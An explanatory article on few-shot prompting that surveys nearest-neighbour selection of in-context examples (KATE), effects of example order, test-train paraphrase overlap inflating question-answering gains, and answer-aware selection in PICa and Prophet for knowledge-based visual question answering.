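# Choosing in-context examples by similarity: nearest-neighbour selection and its effect on few-shot prompting

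## What is few-shot prompting, and why does the choice of examples matter?

Few-shot prompting gives a language model a task by placing a few solved examples in its input, ahead of the new case. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, and few-shot prompting does not change them. The same network can translate a sentence in one request and sort film reviews in the next, with only the input text changing. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model retains nothing from the examples once it has answered. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as a form of pattern completion.

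Few-shot prompting became popular through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The usual way to adapt a model had been fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights by training it further on thousands of labelled examples or more. OpenAI's researchers put examples in the prompt instead. They typically used between 10 and 100, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with an instruction alone (zero-shot), 68.0% with one solved example added (one-shot) and 71.2% with many (few-shot). Each solved example is called a shot or a demonstration, so a 16-shot prompt holds 16 demonstrations. The new case is called the query.

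### What the prompt looks like

Here is a complete two-shot prompt for judging whether a film review is favourable, from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations. The third is the query, which ends where the answer should go. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the surrounding software compares "Positive" with "Negative" and picks the more likely one. The prompt doesn't explain the task or list the permitted answers, so the model must work out both from the two demonstrations. When the answer is free text, as in translation, the model keeps producing tokens until it reaches a stop sign such as a line break.

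Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, put the same thing as a formula. Let C be the string of demonstrations, x the query, and t₁, t₂ and so on the tokens of a possible answer y. Then

p(y | C, x) = p(t₁ | C, x) × p(t₂ | C, x, t₁) × …

with one factor for each token. The weights behind every factor are the same for every task. Apart from the wording of the template, C is all that a user can vary, so whatever the model has to go on about this particular task must come from C.

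Prompts in 2026 still follow this pattern, with more explicit instructions. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They numbered the demonstrations, gave a premise, a hypothesis and an answer for each, and ended with an instruction to reply in exactly one word from a list. For labels of several tokens, such as "Not Entailment", they added up the tokens' log-probabilities and compared the totals.

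### One set for every query, or a new set each time

Demonstrations come from a pool of solved examples, often the training set of a dataset. The training set of SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, has about 67,000 examples. Only a tiny fraction of them fit in a prompt, so a person or a program has to choose which to include.

One design uses the same few demonstrations for every query. A person writes them, draws them at random, or chooses them for difficulty or variety. According to Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, most early work used this design. It lets a person read and correct the whole prompt, and the example pool is no longer needed once the prompt is written. But fixed demonstrations work less well when queries differ a lot from one another. For example, four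 demonstrations about delivery complaints do little to help a model answer a customer who is asking about a refund.

The other design selects examples separately for each query, so the pool has to be available whenever the model runs. It usually relies on an encoder, a trained network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so a program can fetch the pool examples whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. *UniMem* (2026), for instance, uses the training set as the pool and a small open model as the encoder, and puts the three nearest examples at the front of the prompt.

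OpenAI's researchers chose new examples for each GPT-3 test question at random rather than by similarity. Random selection has since become the field's standard baseline. It uses the same model, template and number of examples as the method being tested, but picks the examples at random. Careful experimenters repeat the draw. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) used 16 random examples by default and ran most experiments with five different draws. A selection method has to beat the random baseline to show that its choice of examples helps, because beating a zero-shot prompt shows only that including examples helps.

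A good fixed set of examples can be harder to beat than a random one, and two recent comparisons found little difference between fixed and retrieved examples. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, had a small model extract safety concepts from 300 accident reports. It scored 0.75 points higher with four retrieved examples than with four fixed ones on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false items. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.92 to 2.40, so the true difference could well be zero. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini on six tasks with 200 questions each. Average accuracy was 78.3% with five examples retrieved from a pool of 300, 76.9% with all 300 in one fixed prompt, and 74.5% with no examples.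 The best configuration did not beat the runner-up by a statistically significant margin on any task they could test. Because the retrieved and fixed prompts had such different numbers of examples, this result is better evidence that retrieval reduces the number of examples needed than that it improves accuracy.

### Examples are not documents

Retrieval is better known for another use, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system stores documents as vectors, finds those nearest to the query and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can draw on outside evidence as well as its own weights. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar definition. RAG is easy to confuse with example selection because the machinery is nearly identical, but the retrieved material is different. If a hospital wants a model to assign billing codes to discharge notes,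 document retrieval would fetch pages of the coding manual, which state the rules, while example retrieval would fetch earlier notes together with the codes that a human coder gave them.

Nanyonga and colleagues are explicit about which kind of retrieval they mean. Their system retrieves annotated reports of other accidents to show what a good extraction looks like, and the facts must come from the report being processed. Krazius and colleagues use the label "RAG" loosely for retrieved examples, as does *UniMem*, so a reader who sees a "RAG" score in a results table has to check what the system retrieved.

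In question answering, an example can also supply information as a retrieved document would, because a solved question states a fact. One of Liu and colleagues' test questions asked which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens at Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. Their method retrieved an example from the pool that asked almost the same question and gave the Persian style as its answer. With that example, GPT-3 correctly answered "The Persian gardens", whereas with random examples it named the Shalimar gardens.

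### What the luck of the draw did to GPT-3

The case for choosing carefully began with a small experiment. Liu and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the SST-2 training set, measured GPT-3's accuracy on the test set, and did this five times:

| Random draw | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 5.4 |
| Second | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| Third | 95.8 | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 93.9 | 6.1 |
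| Fifth | 86.9 | 13.1 |

With the same model and task in every row, the error rate roughly triples from the best draw to the worst, from 4.2% to 13.1%. The SST-2 test set has about 1,800 sentences, so each figure is accurate to within a point or two, and test noise cannot explain the worst result. But only one draw was this bad, and the other four landed within two points of each other, so the table is better evidence that a bad draw can happen than of how often it does. The wide gap also suggests that each trial used one set of demonstrations for the whole test, since good and bad luck would have averaged out if every sentence had received its own random draw. A drawback of this fixed design is that a poor set hurts performance on every query.

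Zhao and colleagues prompted a smaller GPT-3, with 2.7 billion weights, using ten random sets of four SST-2 examples, each in every possible order. For that model, order could matter as much as the choice of examples, or more. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In one two-shot prompt, swapping the two examples cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, which is close to chance on a two-way task.

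They also traced part of the cause to GPT-3's bias towards answers that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. On a fact-completion task with four demonstrations, the model gave the last demonstration's answer 16.1 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, and the first demonstration's answer 8.5 points more often. Adding a single demonstration could therefore lower accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues went from no examples to one on a task with 14 topic labels, average accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often just repeated the example's label.

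In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested how the order of examples alone affects accuracy. They took four SST-2 examples, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 arrangements on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some arrangements gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. With most of the failing prompts, the model gave nearly every input the same label. No arrangement worked well across all the models. One that scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 scored 51.6% on the next size down.

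Using a larger model helped only partly. The full GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the deviation was 7.3 points on Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Because of cost, Lu and colleagues tested only two example sets on that model, which is too few to rule out that some sets would perform poorly, as Liu's fifth did.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that order made little difference. When they tried five orderings of the retrieved demonstrations on a set of open questions, accuracy stayed between 41.6% and 42.8%. The two results are probably compatible. Lu's prompts held four random examples with two possible labels, so a run of one label at the end could bias the answer toward that label. Liu's prompts for that task held 64 question-and-answer pairs, nearly all with different answers, so no such run could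 form.

These measurements date from 2021 and concern models that are now outdated. In newer models, most of them small, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) still found in *Order Matters* that changing either the examples or their order moved accuracy by about two points on average. How far that holds for the strongest systems is a question for later. The early experiments established that the examples in a prompt themselves affect accuracy, and that leaving them to chance can lower it.

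When a pool holds thousands of examples, trying every combination to find the best few for a query is infeasible. SST-2's 67,000 examples yield about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets of four, and each set has 24 orders. A method that chooses new examples for each query would have to repeat the search every time, without the correct answer to check which set worked. It therefore needs a quick way to predict, from the query and the pool alone, which examples will help.

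## How are the nearest examples found, and what did the first tests show?

Liu and colleagues based that prediction on resemblance. If a query asks which county a town is in, a solved question about another town's county should help more than one about the Olympics. Their method, KATE (short for "kNN-augmented in-context example selection", where kNN stands for k nearest neighbours), measures resemblance by comparing embeddings. A separate, much smaller network produces the embeddings, because in 2021 outsiders could send prompts to GPT-3 but couldn't access its weights or internal vectors.

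### The procedure

KATE needs a pool of solved examples, an encoder and a number k of demonstrations. It then takes six steps.

1. Encode the pool. The encoder turns the input of each solved example into a vector. The answers stay attached as plain text and have no influence on the vector. This step happens once, and the program stores the result.
2. Encode the query with the same encoder.
3. Score every pool example by how close its vector lies to the query's vector.
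4. Keep the k examples with the highest scores.
5. Put them in order, the most similar first.
6. Write out each chosen input with its answer, add the query at the end, and send the whole text to GPT-3.

In the paper's illustration, the query is "What county is Frederick, MD in?" and the program retrieves "What county is Duluth Minnesota in?" with the answer "St. Louis County". This example shows GPT-3 that the answer should be a county name and how to write it, though it doesn't contain the answer itself, Frederick County.

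The first step is the slowest because the encoder has to process the whole pool. After that, each query requires one pass through the encoder and one comparison with each example in the pool. Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, has a pool of about 79,000 examples, and the encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers each, so scoring the pool takes about 81 million multiplications. GPT-3 needs roughly two thousand times as many to process a single token. KATE keeps the search this fast by scoring each example separately, so it doesn't consider how the chosen examples work together.

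### Two ways to measure closeness

Liu and colleagues used two measures. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the pool example's vector p:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q · p is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points:

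d(q, p) = √((q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + …)

KATE puts a minus sign in front of the distance, so that a higher score always means a closer example.

The two measures can disagree completely about which example is nearest. Take a query at (3, 4) and a pool of four examples, with vectors of two numbers instead of a thousand:

| Pool vector | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Distance after scaling to length one |
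|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| (0, 5) | 0.80 | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| (5, 0) | 0.60 | 4.47 | 0.89 |

Cosine similarity ranks (6, 8) first because it points in the same direction as the query, (3, 4). Euclidean distance ranks it last because it is twice as long as the query, which puts it further away than any other candidate. With k = 1, the two measures would put different demonstrations in the prompt.

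The disagreement comes entirely from length. If every vector is divided by its own length, the query becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8). The last column shows that Euclidean distance then gives the same ranking as the cosine. This always holds. For two vectors a and b of length one,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so the distance shrinks whenever the cosine grows. For (4, 3) the formula gives 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08, and the square root of 0.08 is 0.28, as in the table. Many systems therefore scale all their vectors to length one when they store the pool, after which the choice of measure makes no difference to the ranking.

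KATE used Euclidean distance with one encoder and cosine similarity with the others, so comparing that encoder with the others also changes the measure of closeness.

### Which encoder

All of KATE's encoders started from RoBERTa-large, a network with 355 million weights trained to fill in words hidden from a text. The plain version is this network unchanged. A second version was trained further on natural language inference (NLI), and a third on NLI and then on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs rated for similarity in meaning. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues also trained a version on SST-2, the set of film-review sentences.

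The plain version was not trained to give questions with the same meaning nearby vectors. Training on NLI and STS-B comes much closer to that, so those versions should be better at finding similar questions. None of the four was trained to pick good demonstrations for a language model, though later encoders were.

### Closest against farthest

Before building the full method, Liu and colleagues tested whether closeness mattered. For each of 100 random test questions from Natural Questions, they gave GPT-3 either the 10 closest or the 10 farthest questions in the pool as examples, with distance measured by the plain encoder. GPT-3 answered 46.0% correctly with the closest examples and 31.0% with the farthest. The score is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to an accepted answer after articles and punctuation are removed.

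With 100 questions the margin of error is wide, and a difference of 15 questions is only a little over two standard errors. That is enough to justify a larger experiment, which is how the paper used it. GPT-3 seems to have gained from close examples and done about as well with the most distant ones as with random ones. The comparison with random examples is rough, because their score of 28.6% comes from the full test set, with 64 examples and different questions.

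### Five datasets

The main experiments compared KATE with randomly chosen examples on five datasets, using the same number of demonstrations for both. This table gives the scores from the published 2022 version. The last column is a control that doesn't use GPT-3.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Random | KATE, plain encoder | KATE, NLI encoder | KATE, NLI and STS-B encoder | Neighbours' answers reused |
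|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (accuracy) | 3 | 87.95 | 91.99 | 90.40 | 90.20 | 50.20 |
| ToTTo (BLEU) | 2 | 28.4 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 14.1 |
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| WebQuestions (exact match) | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 23.9 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 62.4 | 26.2 |

The IMDB task is to sort 25,000 film reviews into positive and negative. The demonstrations came from a different dataset, SST-2, to imitate a user who has labelled data for a similar task but not for this one. Over five repeats, the random baseline had a standard deviation of 2.74 points. The two NLI-trained encoders gained less than that, 2.5 and 2.3 points, so a lucky random draw could match them. The plain encoder's gain of 4.0 points is more convincing, and the encoder trained on SST-2 did best of the four, at 93.43%. T5, a smaller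 language model from Google that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the task, scored higher, at 95.2%.

ToTTo asks for a one-sentence description of highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the sentence shares with a human-written one. KATE raised GPT-3's BLEU score from 28.4 to 41.0, about level with the fine-tuned T5 at 41.2. On PARENT, a measure that also checks the sentence against the table, KATE scored 50.6 and T5 scored 53.0.

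One of the paper's examples shows where the improvement came from. The input was a table of college statistics for the basketball player Trey Johnson, who played 32 games and averaged 23.5 points, 4.8 rebounds and 2.3 assists. With random demonstrations, GPT-3 wrote that Johnson averaged 23.5 points "in his senior year at the University of Texas", which is nowhere in the table. KATE retrieved two other players' statistics with their sentences, and GPT-3 wrote "Johnson averaged 23.5 points, 4.8 rebounds and 2.3 assists per game." This is accurate and closely follows the pattern of the retrieved sentences, but it leaves out the 32 games, which the human writer had included. Following that pattern probably caused the omission, since neither retrieved table had a column for games played.

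The three question-answering sets test how well a model recalls facts when it can consult only the prompt. WebQuestions has questions that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA has questions from trivia websites. With its best encoder, KATE beat random selection by 13.0 points on Natural Questions, 9.6 on WebQuestions and 3.2 on TriviaQA. The "45.5%" in Liu and colleagues' abstract is the Natural Questions gain as a percentage of the random-selection score. On Natural Questions and WebQuestions, KATE also beat every fine-tuned T5 in the comparison, the best of which scored 36.6 and 44.7 respectively.

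TriviaQA was the exception. With the plain encoder, KATE scored 57.5, below the random baseline's 59.2. The baseline varied by only 0.4 between repeats, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The abstract's claim that retrieval "consistently outperforms" random selection therefore doesn't hold for every encoder. With an encoder trained on NLI and STS-B to measure similarity of meaning, KATE scored 62.4 on the same questions, with the same pool and number of demonstrations.

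The pattern reverses on IMDB and ToTTo, where each extra round of NLI and STS-B training lowered the score a little. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between those training sets and the task. That explanation fits the SST-2 result, since an encoder trained on sentiment data worked best for sentiment. The change from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity could also have contributed.

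### Pool size, number of examples and order

On Natural Questions, Liu and colleagues retrieved 64 examples from subsets of the pool containing 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 70,000 questions. KATE's score rose with the size of the pool, while the random baseline's hardly changed. A larger pool offers closer neighbours, but random draws from it are no more relevant.

Somebody has to label the pool, so Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022) studied how small it can be in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*. They labelled either 18 examples, which all fitted into one fixed prompt, or 100, from which they retrieved the nearest by cosine similarity for each query. Most of their experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and the dialogue task used Codex, a relative of GPT-3. When they chose at random which examples to label, moving from 18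 to 100 raised accuracy from 77.6% to 89.8% on DBpedia, a topic-labelling task, and from 33.6% to 47.2% on tracking what a customer wants in a dialogue. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on two natural language inference tasks, where the model was close to guessing.

Su and colleagues also found that it matters which examples go into the pool. Their method, vote-k, chooses the first tenth of the examples to be labelled by picking ones that resemble many others but not each other. Once people have labelled these, the language model uses them as demonstrations to answer all the remaining candidates, and vote-k draws the other nine tenths from different levels of the model's confidence. With 100 labelled examples, vote-k beat random selection by an average of 5.2 points across ten tasks. On six of the ten, 18 examples chosen by vote-k did better than 100 chosen at random. If a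 small pool has no example like the query, retrieval can only return a poor match, which may be why the pool's coverage mattered so much.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. On Natural Questions, Liu and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 35 and 64 examples. Both methods improved as the number grew, and KATE was ahead at every setting. On IMDB, using more than three examples brought no further improvement.

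KATE's default order puts the most similar example first, farthest from the query. The reverse order was narrowly the best of the five that Liu and colleagues tried on Natural Questions, but the default did slightly better than the reverse on WebQuestions and TriviaQA, so there is no general rule. Su and colleagues put the most similar example last, arguing that models give extra weight to text near the end of the prompt.

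### Reusing the neighbours' answers

Retrieval alone might explain the results, because if similar questions tend to have the same answer, a program could take the answer from the nearest examples without running a language model. Liu and colleagues tested this with a control that doesn't use GPT-3. For sentiment and question answering, it takes a majority vote among the retrieved examples' answers and uses the nearest example's answer to break ties. For tables, it returns the nearest example's sentence unchanged.

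On ToTTo the control scored only 14.1 BLEU, as one would expect from a sentence written about different data. On IMDB with the plain encoder it scored 50.20%, which is chance level, while KATE scored 91.99% with the same neighbours. The neighbours' labels carried no information about the answer there, so KATE's accuracy came from GPT-3's own classification of the reviews. It is less clear why those neighbours still worked better than random ones.

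The result was very different with the encoder trained on SST-2. Its neighbours' vote was right for 92.46% of the reviews, against KATE's 93.43%, so GPT-3 added only 0.97 points, or about 240 reviews out of 25,000. This is probably because the encoder had learned to separate positive sentences from negative ones, so most of a positive review's neighbours were positive too. The encoder was already a sentiment classifier, and KATE gave GPT-3 its classification in the form of labelled examples. Liu and colleagues read the gap as proof that GPT-3 is "critical to the final results". That is right for the plain encoder, but such a small gap is weak support for it with the tuned one. The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-3 judged the reviews or repeated the labels in the prompt; experiments on copying came later.

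On question answering, the control, which only finds the most similar question in the pool and repeats its answer, scored 24.0 on Natural Questions, 23.9 on WebQuestions and 26.2 on TriviaQA. These scores are well below KATE's, and Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval and GPT-3 work together. Still, 24.0 is a high score for such a simple program, and it means that the nearest neighbour already had the right answer for nearly a quarter of the Natural Questions test questions.

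That is more than enough to produce KATE's gain. GPT-3 with random examples missed 71.4% of the Natural Questions test. If it missed the same share of the questions that the control got right, the nearest neighbour alone would supply answers worth about 17 points that GPT-3 didn't have, compared with KATE's gain of 11.4 points with that encoder. The real figure is probably lower than 17, since questions that people ask repeatedly tend to be about well-known facts, which GPT-3 is more likely to know. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives about 11 points, but KATE lost 1.7 points there with the plain encoder, so having the answer in the prompt does not guarantee a gain.

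### Overlap between training and test questions

Perhaps GPT-3 did better on question answering because the pool contained reworded versions of many test questions, and not because similar examples made it better at answering questions.

A study from the year before KATE makes this a serious possibility. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined the same three datasets. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, they checked up to 50 training questions with a similar answer to see whether any meant the same thing. Two annotators who checked the same 100 questions agreed on 93.

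| Dataset | Test questions with a paraphrase in the training set (%) | Test answers that occur in the training set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 71.7 |
| WebQuestions | 27.5 | 57.9 |

Most of the paraphrases are very close to the test questions. For example, Natural Questions has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" in its test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in its training set. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. Repeated test questions in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 paraphrases in the training set, so an encoder had several chances to find one. The datasets' makers had split the questions at random, and no test question was an exact copy of a training question, so a check for exact duplicates would have found none.

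Lewis and colleagues then built nearly the same control as Liu's, a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It scored 26.7 on Natural Questions, 28.9 on TriviaQA and 26.4 on WebQuestions, each within three points of Liu's version. Nearly all of its success on Natural Questions came from repeated questions, where it scored 69.4. It scored 7.0 on new questions whose answer occurs somewhere in the training set, and 0.0 on the rest, whose answers are not in the training set.

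Liu and colleagues did not score repeated questions separately from the rest, so their results don't show the effect of overlap, but some arithmetic gives an idea of its possible size. If the whole 13.0-point gain on Natural Questions came from the 32.5% of questions that have a paraphrase, GPT-3's score on those questions would have to rise by 40 points. Returning the neighbour's answer scores 69.4 on that group, so GPT-3 would have needed about 30 with random examples and about 70 with KATE. That is possible, but 30 is barely above GPT-3's score on the whole test, and repeated questions are probably easier than average. The explanation is more plausible on WebQuestions and TriviaQA, where the required rises are 35 and only 10 points and the control scored about 80 on the repeated questions. Overlap could explain most of the gain on all three sets, and perhaps all of it.

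The pool-size experiment is also consistent with overlap. If a subset of 1,000 questions is a random sample of the 79,000, it would keep a paraphrase for only about one in 28 of the repeated questions, whereas a subset of 70,000 would keep one for almost all of them. Overlap would therefore make the score rise with pool size, but so would ordinary similarity, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

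Later experiments on another model make the overlap explanation more likely. In *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) gave eight examples to LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They compared random examples with the nearest ones according to a ready-made sentence encoder.

| Task | Random | Nearest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
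| Natural Questions | 21.5 | 39.4 | 17.9 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 60.0 | 63.1 | 3.1 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 39.7 | 42.8 | 3.1 |
| OpenBook QA (elementary science) | 49.8 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 79.1 | 80.7 | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 73.9 | 75.3 | 1.4 |

All six tasks depend on knowledge or common sense, but only Natural Questions had a large gain. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason and found test questions that were paraphrases of training questions. The comparison is imperfect because most of the other tasks only require the model to choose between given options, so an example has less to add. It still suggests that similar examples do little for factual recall unless one of them contains the fact.

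This kind of overlap can't account for all of KATE's gains, though. The IMDB examples came from a different dataset. On ToTTo, Liu and colleagues separated the tables that share many column headings with the training set from those that share none. KATE gained 17.2 BLEU points on the first group and 8.0 on the second, so about half of the benefit remained on unfamiliar tables. In question answering, too, some retrieved examples helped without being paraphrases. For "Where did the Dewey decimal system come from?", KATE retrieved questions about where the Jack Russell terrier's name and the formula for a circle's area came from, both of which had people as answers. GPT-3 then correctly named Melvil Dewey, whereas with random examples it had answered "the library of Congress". The paper shows only three cases, presumably not chosen at random, and in one of them, the Mughal Gardens question,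 the pool did contain a paraphrase.

Whether overlap is a flaw depends on the use. Help desks get the same questions repeatedly, so a system that finds last month's answer is useful there, although a plain lookup may do nearly as well as a language model at a fraction of the cost when most queries are repeats. But we can't infer from the KATE scores that GPT-3 will do 13 points better on questions nobody has asked before.

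Keeping the example pool separate from the test questions is now routine, but it does not remove the problem. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) separates the two before selecting eight demonstrations for each query by counting shared words, so a test item's own annotation can never reach the prompt. This precaution is necessary, but Natural Questions also had separate training and test sets, and its training set still contained paraphrases of test questions.

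A model can also encounter paraphrases of test questions in its training data, without retrieval. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, even though its developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on such rewordings raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. The paper recommends reporting a control benchmark from the same field alongside each target benchmark, because a gain on the target alone suggests that the model has seen the questions before. When examples are selected from a pool, the equivalent check is to score queries that have no paraphrase in the pool separately, as Lewis and colleagues did a few months before KATE appeared.

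## How does answer-aware selection work?

KATE's encoders ranked solved examples by their inputs alone, although the one trained on SST-2 tended to return reviews with the same label as the query. Answer-aware selection deliberately looks for examples whose answers are likely to match or resemble the query's. Because the query's answer is unknown, the method trains a small model on the same kind of question and uses that model's internal vectors to find the query's nearest neighbours.

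The method comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a system gets a photograph and a question about it.

### Questions that need more than the picture

*OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of questions that can't be answered from the photograph alone. For example, one photograph shows a teddy bear, and the question asks which American president is associated with the toy. The picture doesn't show the link to Theodore Roosevelt, so the system has to know the story already or look it up.

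Crowd workers wrote the questions with instructions to fool a "smart robot", and five other workers answered each one. Of the 86,700 questions, 34,921 needed outside knowledge. Some answers recurred too often. Questions about the season in a snowy photograph, for instance, nearly always had the answer "winter", which a model could learn without using the image. To limit this repetition, Marino and colleagues removed questions whose most common answer appeared more than five times. They also removed questions on which no two workers agreed, which left 9,009 training questions and 5,046 test questions.

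If at most about five training questions share a main answer, the pool has at least 1,800 different main answers, so a random demonstration will almost never have the right one.

An answer earns full marks if at least two of the five workers gave it, and partial credit of 0.6 if only one did.

### PICa: describing the picture in words

GPT-3 could read only text, so *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2021) used a separate model to describe each photograph in a one-sentence caption, which was then given to GPT-3. The method is called PICa, for "Prompting GPT-3 via the use of Image Captions". In one example, the caption mentions people with umbrellas in a snowy parking lot, and the question asks for the warmest temperature at which this weather can happen. GPT-3 answered "32 degrees". Some versions added a list of tags from an image-tagging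 service after the caption.

PICa chooses demonstrations in much the same way as KATE, but compares pictures as well as questions. It uses CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its description similar vectors. If t and u are CLIP's vectors for the query's question and picture, and tᵢ and uᵢ those for pool example i, the score is the average of two cosine similarities:

sᵢ = ½ × [cos(t, tᵢ) + cos(u, uᵢ)]

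PICa puts the 16 highest-scoring examples in the prompt, about as many as GPT-3's input limit allowed. It can also spread the top 80 examples over five prompts and keep the answer that GPT-3 gave the highest total log-probability. With captions, tags and five prompts, PICa scored 48.0% on OK-VQA, compared with 39.4% for the best earlier system, which was trained on the whole training set.

*Prompting Large Language Models with Answer Heuristics for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) identifies two weaknesses in this design. The first is that a caption is written without regard to the question and can leave out whatever the question is about. For example, the caption "a group of people walk in a city square" doesn't help with the question "what fruit comes from these trees?", so GPT-3 has to guess. The second weakness is in the choice of demonstrations.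 Yang and colleagues had also tested a version that chose demonstrations by comparing the correct answers, which would be unavailable in real use, and none of their selection methods that worked without those answers performed nearly as well.

### Prophet, step by step

Shao and colleagues' method, Prophet, keeps PICa's captions and prompt layout and adds a small VQA model that can see the photograph.

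1. Train the small model on the pool, which is the OK-VQA training set.
2. Run every pool example through it and store the vector it computes just before its answer layer.
3. Run the query through it and take the same vector.
4. Rank the pool examples by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's, and keep the N nearest as demonstrations.
5. Record the small model's K most probable answers to the query, with its confidence in each.
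6. Write the demonstrations, the caption, the question and the recorded answers into a prompt, and let GPT-3 give the final answer.

The small model is an improved version of MCAN, an existing VQA network. Shao and colleagues first trained it on large sets of ordinary questions about pictures, leaving out any photograph that appears in the OK-VQA test, and then on OK-VQA itself. Training took four days on a single graphics card. The model can only choose from a fixed list of 4,477 answers. It scored 53.0% without GPT-3, five points above PICa. Without the preliminary training, the same network scored only 35.6%.

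The network has two parts. A backbone M merges the photograph v and the question q into one vector z, the fused feature:

z = M(v, q)

The answer layer then turns z into a confidence score for each answer on the list:

y = σ(Wz + b)

W is a table of learned weights with one row for each answer, b is a list of learned constants, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Step 4 does not use y. It sorts the pool by cos(z, zᵢ), where zᵢ is the fused feature of pool example i. This is the same search as KATE's, except that the vectors come from a different source.

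### The latent answer space

Only one linear step separates z from the answer scores, so Shao and colleagues conjecture that the vectors lie in a "latent answer space", where inputs with nearby values of z tend to have similar answers as well as similar pictures and questions.

Some algebra supports half of the conjecture. Before the sigmoid, the score of answer j is wⱼ · z + bⱼ, where wⱼ is that answer's row in W. For two inputs with fused features z and z′, the scores differ by

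|wⱼ · (z − z′)| ≤ ‖wⱼ‖ × ‖z − z′‖

so if the two vectors are close, the model must score every answer on the list almost equally for both. Cosine similarity is a slightly looser test because it ignores length. If z′ is twice z, the products wⱼ · z all double, which changes the confidences but, apart from the effect of b, leaves the order of the answers the same.

Two inputs can have the same best answer and still be far apart in z, because z also contains information about the picture and the question. The search therefore favours examples that resemble the query in content as well as in answer. Shao and colleagues intend this, and suggest that ranking by the scores y would discard details that GPT-3 could use.

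The algebra also describes only the answers that the small model favours, and the model's first choice is wrong almost half the time. When z points towards a wrong answer, the nearest examples will tend to have that answer too. The pool and the query aren't quite comparable either, because the small model was trained on the pool's answers but not on the query's.

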